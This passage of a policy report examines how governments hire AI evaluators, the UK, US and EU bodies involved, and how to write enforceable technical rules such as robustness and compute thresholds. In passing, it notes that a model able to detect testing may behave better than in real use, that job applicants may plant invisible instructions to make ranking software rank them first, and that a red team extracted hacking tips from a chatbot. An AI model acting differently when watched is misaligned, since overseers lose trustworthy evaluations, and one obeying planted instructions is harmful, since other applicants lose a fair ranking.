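Conflict-of-interest rules can cost a recruit far more than a lower salary. Developers pay partly in shares that staff receive over several years, and a government can't comfortably let people test a company they partly own. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI and was an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, as The Star reported in May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. Each £1,000 of that stake could have become £225,000, before dilution by newer investors. In the United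 States, the centre's hacking specialists must declare their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after. LawAI points out that ethics offices may have to judge shareholdings case by case, so candidates may not know in advance what they will have to give up.

### How AISI got round the ordinary rules

Civil service salaries depend on grade, so AISI raises pay by adding a "technical allowance" to the ordinary salary. At the highest advertised level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The level below has the same base, so only the allowance differs. Even at the lowest level, the allowance adds at least 63% to a base of £39,850.

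Paying staff a supplement on top of base salary costs AISI less than raising the base by the same amount, because its 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. At the highest level, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000. In its job adverts, AISI justifies departing from the usual pay framework for government technologists by citing the depth of expertise the jobs need.

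Hiring quickly required a different exception. British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, but section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, exempt an appointment when the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 AISI's department argued that the team had an urgent task and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

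The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals". It exempted a defined type of post and set conditions for filling it. AISI could then recruit within those conditions, apparently without making a new case for each person. The pilot began with a small number of people. AISI reported regularly on how it used the approvals, and the Commission then raised the number of exceptions the department could make. By January 2026 the Commission had extended the method to other organisations.

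Candidates still go through multiple technical and behavioural interviews, and recruits need at least a basic security check and must follow the Civil Service Code. The Commission monitors whether AISI keeps to the conditions, and exceptions are meant to provide specialist skills for a fixed period. The Commission publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, but that is roughly director level, so most researcher appointments probably fall below it. Outsiders therefore depend on the Commission to notice if a small team starts hiring its friends. The published account of the pilot's success also comes from the Commission and AISI, which designed the pilot together.

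AISI still advertises posts openly, as it did in summer 2026. Class approvals help most when AISI already knows what kind of specialist it needs and a normal competition would take too long.

### American routes into government

The US federal government has more ways round its ordinary hiring rules than Britain does. The simplest is direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates appoint anyone who meets the requirements, without ranking applicants or giving veterans their usual preference. NIST used it for the centre's hacking specialists. It speeds up selection but doesn't make the job more secure. Their appointments were for a limited term, which NIST could extend to a maximum of four years, and might begin with a one-year trial. The job ends automatically after such a trial unless someone certifies in writing that keeping the employee "advances the public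 interest".

Posts in the "excepted service" are outside the competitive hiring system. One category, Schedule A, lets agencies skip the formal rating and ranking, which could in theory reduce selection to a few weeks.

Agencies can also borrow researchers, who bring fresh knowledge but take much of it with them when they leave. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows university staff to work in a federal agency for up to two years, which can be extended by two more, while they keep their university job. NIST also has universities employ researchers who work on its projects. One such post, described in NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)*, involved contributing to AI standards and paid $60,000 to $120,000. The US centre announced in December 2025 that it would use guest researchers and work with non-profits as well as hire staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI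 Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

Fellowships bring in people for a year or two. The General Services Administration announced a new class of Presidential Innovation Fellows in 2026. But selection for a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used to choose finalists for the Presidential Management Fellows programme and leave agencies to hire them. In the ten years before the programme closed in 2025, about half the finalists never got a federal post. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they took, and many finalists probably found other work while they waited.

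### The hiring surge, the cuts and the Tech Force

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 started a hiring drive for AI specialists. According to *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025), the White House had reported 250 hires by October 2024, and a task force planned more than 500 more by September 2025. Brookings found that federal job adverts mentioning AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024.

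The Trump administration then cut the federal workforce. New federal employees serve a probationary period of up to three years, during which agencies can dismiss them more easily. Cuts that start with probationary staff therefore fall hardest on the skills the government has just begun to hire. In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. Frazier treats them as roughly 500 AI experts, which overstates the loss to AI work, since the figure covered probationary staff across all of NIST, including people who worked on semiconductor subsidies. The figure also counts planned dismissals, so it doesn't show how many people left.

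Brookings concluded in April 2026 that it was unclear how much of the newly hired AI talent the government had lost. The evidence that recruitment fell is clearer. Since the start of 2025, agencies had posted 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, or about 11 a month, compared with about 26 a month in 2024, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of job.

By June 2026, OPM was recruiting again, using methods the Biden administration had also used, such as shared job postings and technology fellowships (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). In August, it told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and aim for at least 33% of outside hires to be early-career (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

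The largest new programme is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to hire 1,000 people, mostly for two years. It hires under Schedule A, but only about 10 people had started work by May 2026 and 60 by June. In November, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). At the average pace since June, the programme would reach 1,000 around May 2027, a year before the first recruits finish their terms.

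The special hiring route removed only some of the delay. OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but each agency has to hire them, pay them and get them ready to work. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that getting them ready takes too long. Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. He was temporarily put on leave over it.

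The Tech Force may do little for AI testing even if it reaches its target, because most of its projects involve replacing old computer systems or using AI in government services. LawAI argues that evaluating AI would suit the programme and attract stronger candidates, but the published list of projects doesn't include such work.

### Why the AI Office has struggled to recruit

The AI Office faces several of these obstacles, including rigid pay scales. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that hiring takes several months and that some candidates have accepted other jobs in the meantime. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the office faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities, though apparently no formal quota. Many of the best European specialists have moved to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

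These problems affected senior posts too. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head for its AI Safety unit. It also had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that post had closed the previous December. The Office did recruit 27 technology specialists in two rounds, and the safety unit attracted people from Oxford, Google and AISI.

In 2026 the European Commission's AI Office tried to expand its enforcement team. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 contract jobs for 2027, probably much the same posts as the 38 announced that summer. The jobs are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so only some of the recruits will test models. The technical profiles are sensibly broad and include knowledge of model evaluation, hacking, computing infrastructure or the theft of model weights.

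The terms are less attractive. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six, and the jobs depend on budgets that the EU had not yet agreed. Applicants had to register in two places by 8 September. The Commission then searches its database whenever a post becomes free and may invite the best matches to a test, an interview or both. A candidate who applied on the last day would wait almost four months for the earliest job in 2027 and could wait more than a year, which someone with an offer from a developer is unlikely to do.

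Raising salaries would be difficult because the same rules set pay for contract staff across the EU's institutions. The Commission could more easily offer longer first contracts and test applicants before a vacancy arises.

### How long staff stay and where they go

Few reliable figures exist on how long AI specialists stay in government. The evidence consists mostly of contract lengths and individual job moves. The contracts set an upper limit of two years in most of the Tech Force, four in the US centre's direct-hire posts and six at the AI Office. A team of 30 would have to replace 15 people a year if everyone left after two years, but only five a year if everyone stayed for six.

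Short terms are a much bigger problem when hiring is slow. Suppose a post stays empty for nine months each time somebody leaves. With two-year terms, it is empty for 0.75 of every 2.75 years, or 27% of the time. With six-year terms, the share falls to 11%. If the government could hire in a week, the post would be empty only about 1% of the time, even with two-year terms. Fast hiring can make short terms workable, but it doesn't preserve what the previous person knew, such as why an old test gives odd results with a new kind of model.

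Specialists have moved between government and AI developers in both directions, and from one government body to another. Jade Leung led a governance team at OpenAI before joining AISI, and Geoffrey Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from AISI to the AI Office. Matt Clifford went from advising the British Prime Minister on AI to Anthropic. Journalists and politicians noticed these moves, but less prominent engineers may behave quite differently, so the examples can't show what share of people who leave government join a developer.

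Some officials want to keep more of the technologists who join government for short terms. A House bill from November 2026 would give technology fellows a faster path to permanent federal jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). LawAI suggests that the White House let people who complete the Tech Force apply for permanent posts without competing against the public, as returning Peace Corps volunteers can. If they kept that right for three years, they could work in industry and then return to government.

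### Moving between developers and government

People who have worked at an AI developer know things that a government has trouble learning otherwise. The Star reports that AISI's researchers are not told how leading models are built and trained, even though the institute describes its access to developers as privileged. A former employee can't reveal trade secrets but can still recognise an implausible explanation or know which internal test results to ask for. The same knowledge helps with drafting rules. Harry Law of Cambridge, formerly at DeepMind, told Transformer that setting computing-power thresholds or audit requirements takes people who understand how developers train and deploy models.

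People can also become skilled at technical government work without industry experience. Xander Davies, who helps lead AISI's misuse team, joined after Harvard. In spring 2026, AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A government that can't attract many people from AI developers can still train strong graduates if it has experienced staff to teach them.

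The objection to hiring people who come from AI developers, or hope to join one, is that they may go easy on those companies. Conflicts involving a past employer are simpler to handle than those involving a future one, because the official can sell shares, declare any remaining interests and stay out of decisions about the company. But in a field with few developers, staying out can exclude an official from much of the work. If a team tests models from four developers in equal numbers, an evaluator who can't work on one developer's models misses a quarter of the work, and perhaps the quarter they know best.

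A conflict of interest involving a possible future employer is harder to deal with because there is nothing yet to declare. An evaluator who earns £145,000 and could soon earn £250,000 at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy Anthropic, even if nobody there has made an offer. A ban on joining a developer for six months after leaving would reduce the temptation. It would also cost that person about £125,000 in lost salary unless the government kept paying them, and some candidates would refuse the government job because of it.

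Clifford's move shows that the problem is not limited to testing. In a letter about the case, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked what would stop commercially valuable information from the public research agency reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts are too serious to be resolved by abstaining from decisions. Clifford would hold both roles at once, which is more troubling than moving from one to the other.

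The Tech Force is designed to move people between companies and government. Partner companies nominate employees, who take unpaid leave or resign, and the programme expects that they can generally keep their unvested shares. OPM advertises that the companies also help participants find private-sector jobs afterwards. Brookings warns that agencies need to deal with real or perceived conflicts of interest in such programmes. The risk is greatest when a participant helps to choose software or assess a company's product, and smaller when they repair an old benefits system.

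There is little direct evidence that former industry staff distort results. AISI employs people from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and it has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. That makes crude favouritism unlikely, but staff could still soften a report or fail to propose a test, and AISI keeps much of its research private. Publishing regularly and using a second evaluator with no ties to the company being tested would probably protect the results better than a ban on hiring from industry, which would also exclude many of the people who know most.

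### Whether mission makes up for lower pay

Many people in the field believe that governments can hire excellent specialists without matching private pay, because the work matters and offers access they can't get elsewhere. The best evidence is AISI, which hired more than 100 technical staff in under three years despite a top salary below OpenAI's lowest in London. Its adverts offer access to unreleased models, work with national security experts and direct contact with the Prime Minister's office. Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to The Star, and some call their time there a "tour of duty".

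But these are the people who accepted, and nobody knows how many good candidates declined over money. The Star also reports that AISI finds recruiting difficult. AISI relied on pay as well as mission, giving its most senior researchers more than the base salary of £74,605. That base salary was less than a third of the bottom of Anthropic's range, and it seems unlikely that so many would have come for it alone.

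The AI Office has a similar mission and much stronger legal powers, yet it struggled. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because the Office was also slower and could hire only EU citizens. The two people who left it for AISI are slightly better evidence, since they stayed in public service and apparently weren't just seeking the highest salary. Two people are too few to settle anything, but their moves are consistent with the idea that candidates join government for the mission and choose between governments partly on pay and working conditions.

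The appeal of the mission also depends on things a personnel department doesn't control. The US centre's work became more important in 2026, but it still lost staff, and it lost a new director within days. AISI's advert for its misuse team, open until 30 September, promised access to several models before their release. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI. If that became normal, AISI would find it harder to persuade a specialist to take £145,000 when a developer that pays far more can also offer access to its own unreleased models.

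## What makes a technical rule enforceable

A government that has hired people who can test AI systems still needs rules it can enforce with those tests. The engineers at the invented ministry found a gap of nine percentage points but lost in court because the law required only "appropriately fair" software. American car safety regulators lost a similar case in 1972, when a court struck down part of their crash-test rule. They repaired the rule, which now shows how much a legal text must specify before anyone can prove a breach.

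### Eight elements of a crash-test rule

The rule comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the United States. The details below are from the 2016 edition of *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*.

| What a rule must fix | How the crash-test rule fixes it |
|---|---|
| Who must comply | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles |
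| Object | New cars and other vehicles of listed types and weights |
| Quantity | Forces and accelerations on a dummy, including a head injury score |
| Test method | A crash into a fixed, rigid barrier at any speed up to 30 or 35 mph, depending on the car's certification |
| Limit and margin of error | A head injury score of at most 700, with set tolerances for the dummy's position |
| Evidence | Instrument readings from the 300 milliseconds after impact |
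| Consequence | A recall and civil penalties |
| Revision | NHTSA amends the rule after public consultation |

To calculate the head injury score, engineers take the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), over an interval of up to 15 milliseconds. They raise it to the power of 2.5 and multiply by the length of the interval in seconds. The score is the highest result for any such interval. A head that slows at a steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 418 and passes, while one that slows at 80 g for the same time scores about 859 and fails.

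Several smaller provisions close loopholes for manufacturers. The dummy's torso may lean 2 degrees either way, but the car has to pass at every angle in that range, so the manufacturer can't blame a failure on the dummy's posture. A manufacturer with a choice of tests must choose by the time it certifies the car and can't switch later. Some cars have sensors that turn off the airbag unless they detect a human, and their manufacturers must give NHTSA the means to make the car treat a dummy as a person. AI evaluators need something similar, because a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use.

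In 1972 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the crash-test dummy specification in a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule because it lacked the objectivity the law required. The dummy's neck could be very stiff or very flexible, so two laboratories could follow the specification and still get different readings. NHTSA had promised to disregard failures caused by differences between dummies, but the court didn't accept this, because officials would still have been relying on their own judgement. The court did let NHTSA demand safety technology that manufacturers had yet to develop, but not make them invent the test as well.

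Even a well-specified test gives varying results. NHTSA (1997) discussed 27 related tests that used only a dummy's head. The scores ranged from 1,611 to 2,095, or about 13% either side of the midpoint. If full crash tests varied as much, a manufacturer would have to aim for about 620 to be confident of staying under a limit of 700.

Keeping the rule usable takes continuous work. Laboratories follow a separate manual, NHTSA's *TP-208 Occupant Crash Protection*, which explains how to seat each type of dummy and has reached at least its thirteenth revision. The rule's coverage of trucks has also narrowed, from trucks in general in the 2016 edition to only those designed to carry at least one person in a later text of *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*. That change would exclude a driverless delivery vehicle with no seats.

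### Four kinds of rule

The crash-test rule sets a level of performance and leaves manufacturers to decide how to reach it. A government can also prescribe a design, require a management process or require disclosure. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Management rules target the firm's planning, design rules its actions, and performance rules the results. They consider disclosure a simple form of management rule when it is meant to change the firm's behaviour, since a firm has to gather information before it can manage a risk. Disclosure has its own row here because the authority needs different skills for it.

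| Kind of rule | Example for hiring software | What the authority must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The software may not use an applicant's date of birth | Know which designs work, and update the rule when technology changes |
| Performance | Rejection rates for two age groups may differ by at most two points | Measure the result reliably, with its own data and access to the software |
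| Management | The provider must identify risks, set up controls and check that they work | Tell a serious plan from a superficial one, and find out whether the firm follows it |
| Disclosure | The provider must publish its test results | Check that the information is true and complete |

Compliance with a design rule is often the easiest to check, but a system can comply and still defeat the rule's purpose. For example, software that never sees an applicant's date of birth can still infer their age from the year they left school.

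Coglianese and Lazer's framework explains why governments that have few measurements tend to rely on management and disclosure rules. A performance rule works when the authority can measure results at a reasonable cost, and a design rule works when firms are similar and their technology is stable. If neither is true, the authority can still require firms to plan, since they know their own operations best.

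American food safety inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. So in 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to find the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and keep records. Inspectors can review the records and take their own samples.

AI has both problems, since its results are hard to measure and its uses vary enormously. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) cites a similar argument by Coglianese and Crum, who favour management by the developers and users of AI but also want regulatory capacity and continuing scrutiny. A management rule therefore reduces the need for measurement but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to notice when a long risk file leaves out the main risk.

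A management rule can also require very little. A Massachusetts law required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans, which stayed confidential.

Performance rules have drawbacks too. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) advises governments to consider how they will enforce each alternative and what unintended consequences it may have. A performance rule without a working test may be worse than a management rule, because it wrongly suggests that somebody is checking the results.

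### Rewriting "an appropriate level" of robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness, which roughly means that they keep working when their inputs are faulty, unusual or hostile. The article requires providers to state a system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Vagueness* that the article sets no metrics or thresholds either. They suggest asking which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand.

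An authority that can't judge how well a system performs can check its paperwork instead. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no check of whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A system that failed every test would pass this check as long as the reports existed.

Software that ranks job applications counts as high-risk under the Act, so it can serve as the example for a stricter clause.

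A rule for hiring software might require the provider to test each new version before selling it. "Version" has to be defined, because if only major releases count, a provider can put a risky change into a minor update. A provider might also claim that its product "recommends" candidates and doesn't rank them, so the rule should define the software it covers by how employers use it.

The clause has to specify what should stay stable, which could be the software's scores, the order of the candidates or the decision to shortlist someone. Applicants care most about the decision, so the clause can use the share of decisions that stay the same after a change that should not matter. But software that rejects everyone would score 100%, so the clause also needs to set a minimum level of accuracy.

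A high accuracy score can also mislead. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no" could score about as well. They argue that choosing and balancing metrics, picking test data and setting a threshold all involve value judgements about which errors matter.

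Harmless changes to a job application include a different file format, a spelling mistake or an equivalent job title. Applicants may also try to trick the software, for example by adding invisible instructions to rank them first. If the law lists the exact changes to be tested, a provider can train its software on only those. The law can instead list types of change and let the authority choose specific ones without announcing them. The software should have to pass for each type separately, because a good average could hide frequent rejections of people who make spelling mistakes in a second language.

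The authority should supply the applications used in the test, so that it doesn't have to accept a sample that the vendor picked, as the hypothetical ministry did. It would then need a lawful source of realistic applications, staff to prepare them and a way to keep them from leaking.

**The limit.** *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a formula for turning "appropriate" into a number:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

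The baseline is the robustness that the provider claims in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop it declares acceptable. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard. With a baseline of 98%, a tolerance of two points and a floor of 95%, the software must reach 96%. A provider that claims only 90% must still reach 95%, because the floor applies. Without a floor, a provider could make the test easier by claiming less, and applicants would have no protection against this. As of October 2026, no harmonised standard had set such a floor.

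A fixed limit of 95% for everyone would be simpler. It would also make the value judgement plain, because up to 500 of every 10,000 decisions could then depend on something like a typing error. Elected politicians, or a regulator that answers to them, should decide how many such decisions are acceptable.

**The margin of error.** The clause also has to specify whether the uncertainty from a small sample counts for or against the provider. Suppose the provider must show with 95% confidence that the true rate of stable decisions is at least 95%. Software that keeps 96% of its decisions stable in a sample of 2,000 passes, because the lower bound is about 95.3%. In a sample of 400, the same rate gives a lower bound of about 94.4%, so the software fails.

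With evidence, a consequence and a revision procedure added, the clause could read:

> Before selling a new version of software that employers use to rank job applications, the provider must test it on 2,000 applications that the authority supplies. Any change to the model or its ranking instructions creates a new version. For each type of change listed in the annex, the provider must show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of shortlisting decisions stay the same. The version must also reach the minimum accuracy set in the annex. The provider must keep the results and the version for five years, and the authority may repeat the test with new examples. The provider may not sell a version that fails. The authority must review the annex every year.

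This version is much longer than the original and covers only one product. It also doesn't cover every harm, since software could pass while consistently rejecting older applicants. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to define shared principles and terms, and more specific ones to identify the risks in each field. A regularly updated repository would hold the tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose new ones. The annex in this example would fit well in that repository, but an authority would need people to maintain an annex for every kind of high-risk system.

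### A threshold that is easy to count

The AI Act does set one clear number: the 10²⁵ computing operations above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. Officials can check a developer's estimate against hardware records. For example, 16,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about 18 days.

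Even a rule based on a number has a margin of error. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers choose how to estimate the computation used to train a model, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit of 10²⁵.

The bigger weakness of a computing threshold is that it measures how much computing went into a model, while the law is meant to limit the harm the model could do. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one and get much of its ability for far less computing. They can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question. As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below the threshold while older, weaker ones stay above it.

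The Act allows for corrections. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Officials can use the threshold to sort models without testing them, but they need to know what the models can do to make these corrections.

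### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The code of practice explains what developers should do once these duties apply. The AI Office organised the drafting, and 13 independent experts led it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. About 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The work began at the end of September 2024, went through three drafts and ended on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. It was still much faster than the work on EN 18286, the quality management standard, which took about three years.

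*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed. The code also affects companies that reject it, because the Commission promised to place more trust in signatories and told other developers to expect more requests for information.

Officials can check some of the code's measures with little technical skill. A signatory must have a written safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before its release. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Once an incident is known, an official can establish whether the report was late by comparing dates.

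The code is harder to enforce on how much risk is acceptable. Signatories must define levels of risk in terms of measurable model capabilities, but they choose the levels themselves. If a developer sets its limit at completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a testing institute can check whether a model reaches it. A limit such as "substantially increases the risk of a major cyber attack" would first lead to an argument about what the words mean.

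If a developer in a formal dialogue with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, Christoph explains. Officials who know what to ask for could insist on measurable commitments, which would give that developer a precise rule even though the general law stays vague.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

For high-risk systems, the EU expected harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records that the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026, EN 18286 was the only one of these standards the EU had published. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

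The quality management standard was finished first, while prEN 18229-2, the planned standard on accuracy and robustness, was still in development. This order fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory that management rules are easier to write when results are hard to measure, though it may have had other causes.

The delay led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that gave stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 to comply and systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary in *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

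The Commission originally proposed to link the start date to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date, but the final law uses fixed dates. Under the original proposal, a company with experts on the drafting committee could have gained time by slowing the work down. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but they may arrive before the standards are ready.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A delay doesn't change those demands, and it doesn't define "appropriate" either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy and robustness standard to explain how to choose, measure and document metrics, but to leave the hard judgements to providers and eventually to the authorities.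 If so, a national authority will still have to argue product by product that a provider's threshold was too low.

### NIST's framework and California's SB 53

The United States has relied more on frameworks that companies adopt or write themselves. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has a list of desired outcomes. One outcome is that the organisation has evaluated and documented a system's security and resilience. The framework deliberately doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and it contains no penalties.

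NIST's framework is voluntary, so nobody can breach it, and NIST didn't write it for courts. It gives companies and officials a common vocabulary, and it can apply to a bank as well as a hospital. Another law can still give it legal force. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence in certain cases if they discover a violation themselves and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Prosecutors may struggle to prove that a company did not "substantially comply" with a text with so few fixed requirements.

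California's SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, goes further. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and explain significant changes to it within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

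California's SB 53 combines disclosure with management by requiring developers to publish a plan and follow it. The duty to follow the plan makes it stronger than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. California's attorney general doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, only that the developer promised a test and didn't run it. Internal emails or a whistleblower, whom the law protects, might reveal this.

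Each developer writes its own promises, so a careful lawyer will keep them vague. A promise to "conduct appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to "run tests A, B and C before every release". Customers, journalists and staff may push for more detail, but the law sets no minimum level of safety. A developer can also lower its standard if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the framework duty. For a much larger company, bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

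### Flexible or precise wording

The best argument for flexible wording is that AI changes faster than governments can revise detailed rules. A law that had named AISI's hardest cyber range as its test would already need an amendment, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", an example from *From Principles to Rules* (2024), would still apply to a model that works quite differently from today's.

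Precise rules can also direct effort to the wrong place. The crash-test rule saved thousands of lives, but NHTSA (1995) found that the test dummy rarely hit the frame around the windscreen, so the test did little to prevent head injuries from hitting it. The main crash test also used a dummy the size of an average man, so manufacturers could pass it with an airbag that was dangerous to people of other sizes. In 2000, NHTSA had to add new dummies and tests because airbags were seriously injuring people, particularly small women and young children (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*).

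When a rule is worded precisely, a company knows what it must do before it spends money on a product. Under a vague duty, a large developer can pay lawyers to defend its interpretation, while a small one may have to guess. Precision also protects companies from officials who apply the same words differently to favoured and unpopular firms.

Vague duties are especially hard to apply to AI. Courts normally judge "reasonable care" by what other people would have done. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that judges can't assess an AI system's decisions this way. Where regulators can measure both human and machine performance, as in reading medical scans, it suggests minimum standards that would probably start at the human level and might rise later. Most human activities have no agreed measure of performance, so those measures still have to be developed.

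A sensible compromise is to put the duty in the law and the test in an annex that the authority can revise, as in the hiring example. This works only if the authority has staff who notice when the test is out of date.

Since 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban includes systems built for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Requiring "reasonable" safeguards leaves room for better ones as they appear, and "reproducible" gives inspectors something to test. But the preamble doesn't specify how often a result must recur. An inspector who gets one forbidden image in 1,000 attempts will have to decide whether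 that is enough, and may have to defend the decision in court.

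## Using outside experts: research centres, contractors and licensed auditors

Governments often buy technical work from research centres and companies, or require the firms they regulate to hire an auditor. This contracted expertise differs from a government's own capacity mainly in who has the knowledge when the contract ends. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build the Zero Energy range, for example, but AISI's own staff ran the tests and could investigate an odd result. An agency that had bought only the final score would have to ask the supplier about it.

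How far outside experts can replace an agency's own staff depends on who pays them, who chooses them, who sees their results and who decides what to do next.

### Research centres that the government funds

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is an American organisation that works for a government agency over the long term without being part of it. A university, non-profit or company runs the centre under an agreement with the agency, known as the sponsor. For example, the California Institute of Technology manages the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The sponsor funds the centre, picks the operator, sets the goals and receives the results, while the government makes official decisions. The centre must work in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the sponsor.

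The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC for the Commerce Department. The laboratory would develop ways to evaluate AI models, support international standards, look for security flaws and advise on export controls. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example for the full version is the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That budget is almost five times what the administration requested for all of CAISSI in 2027.

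Commerce would first have to show that no existing organisation meets the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days and find an operator. These steps took 17 months for its current cybersecurity centre, from the first notice in April 2013 to the contract with the non-profit MITRE in September 2014. NIST says it has since made a separate agreement with MITRE for new AI centres.

Federal rules also require the sponsor to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the centre's work objectively. The proposal gives this job to CAISI, which was optimistic even before CAISI lost its director and stopped publishing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes CAISI as too poorly resourced to evaluate the most advanced AI threats independently. Judging an evaluation takes fewer people than carrying one out, so the two papers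 don't quite contradict each other. But Commerce would probably have to strengthen CAISI before it could supervise a laboratory several times larger.

Mingyan Liu, in a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests using existing federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) to check the NSA's classified tests under Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would designate the centres. Liu suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one of MITRE's centres, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from AI developers.

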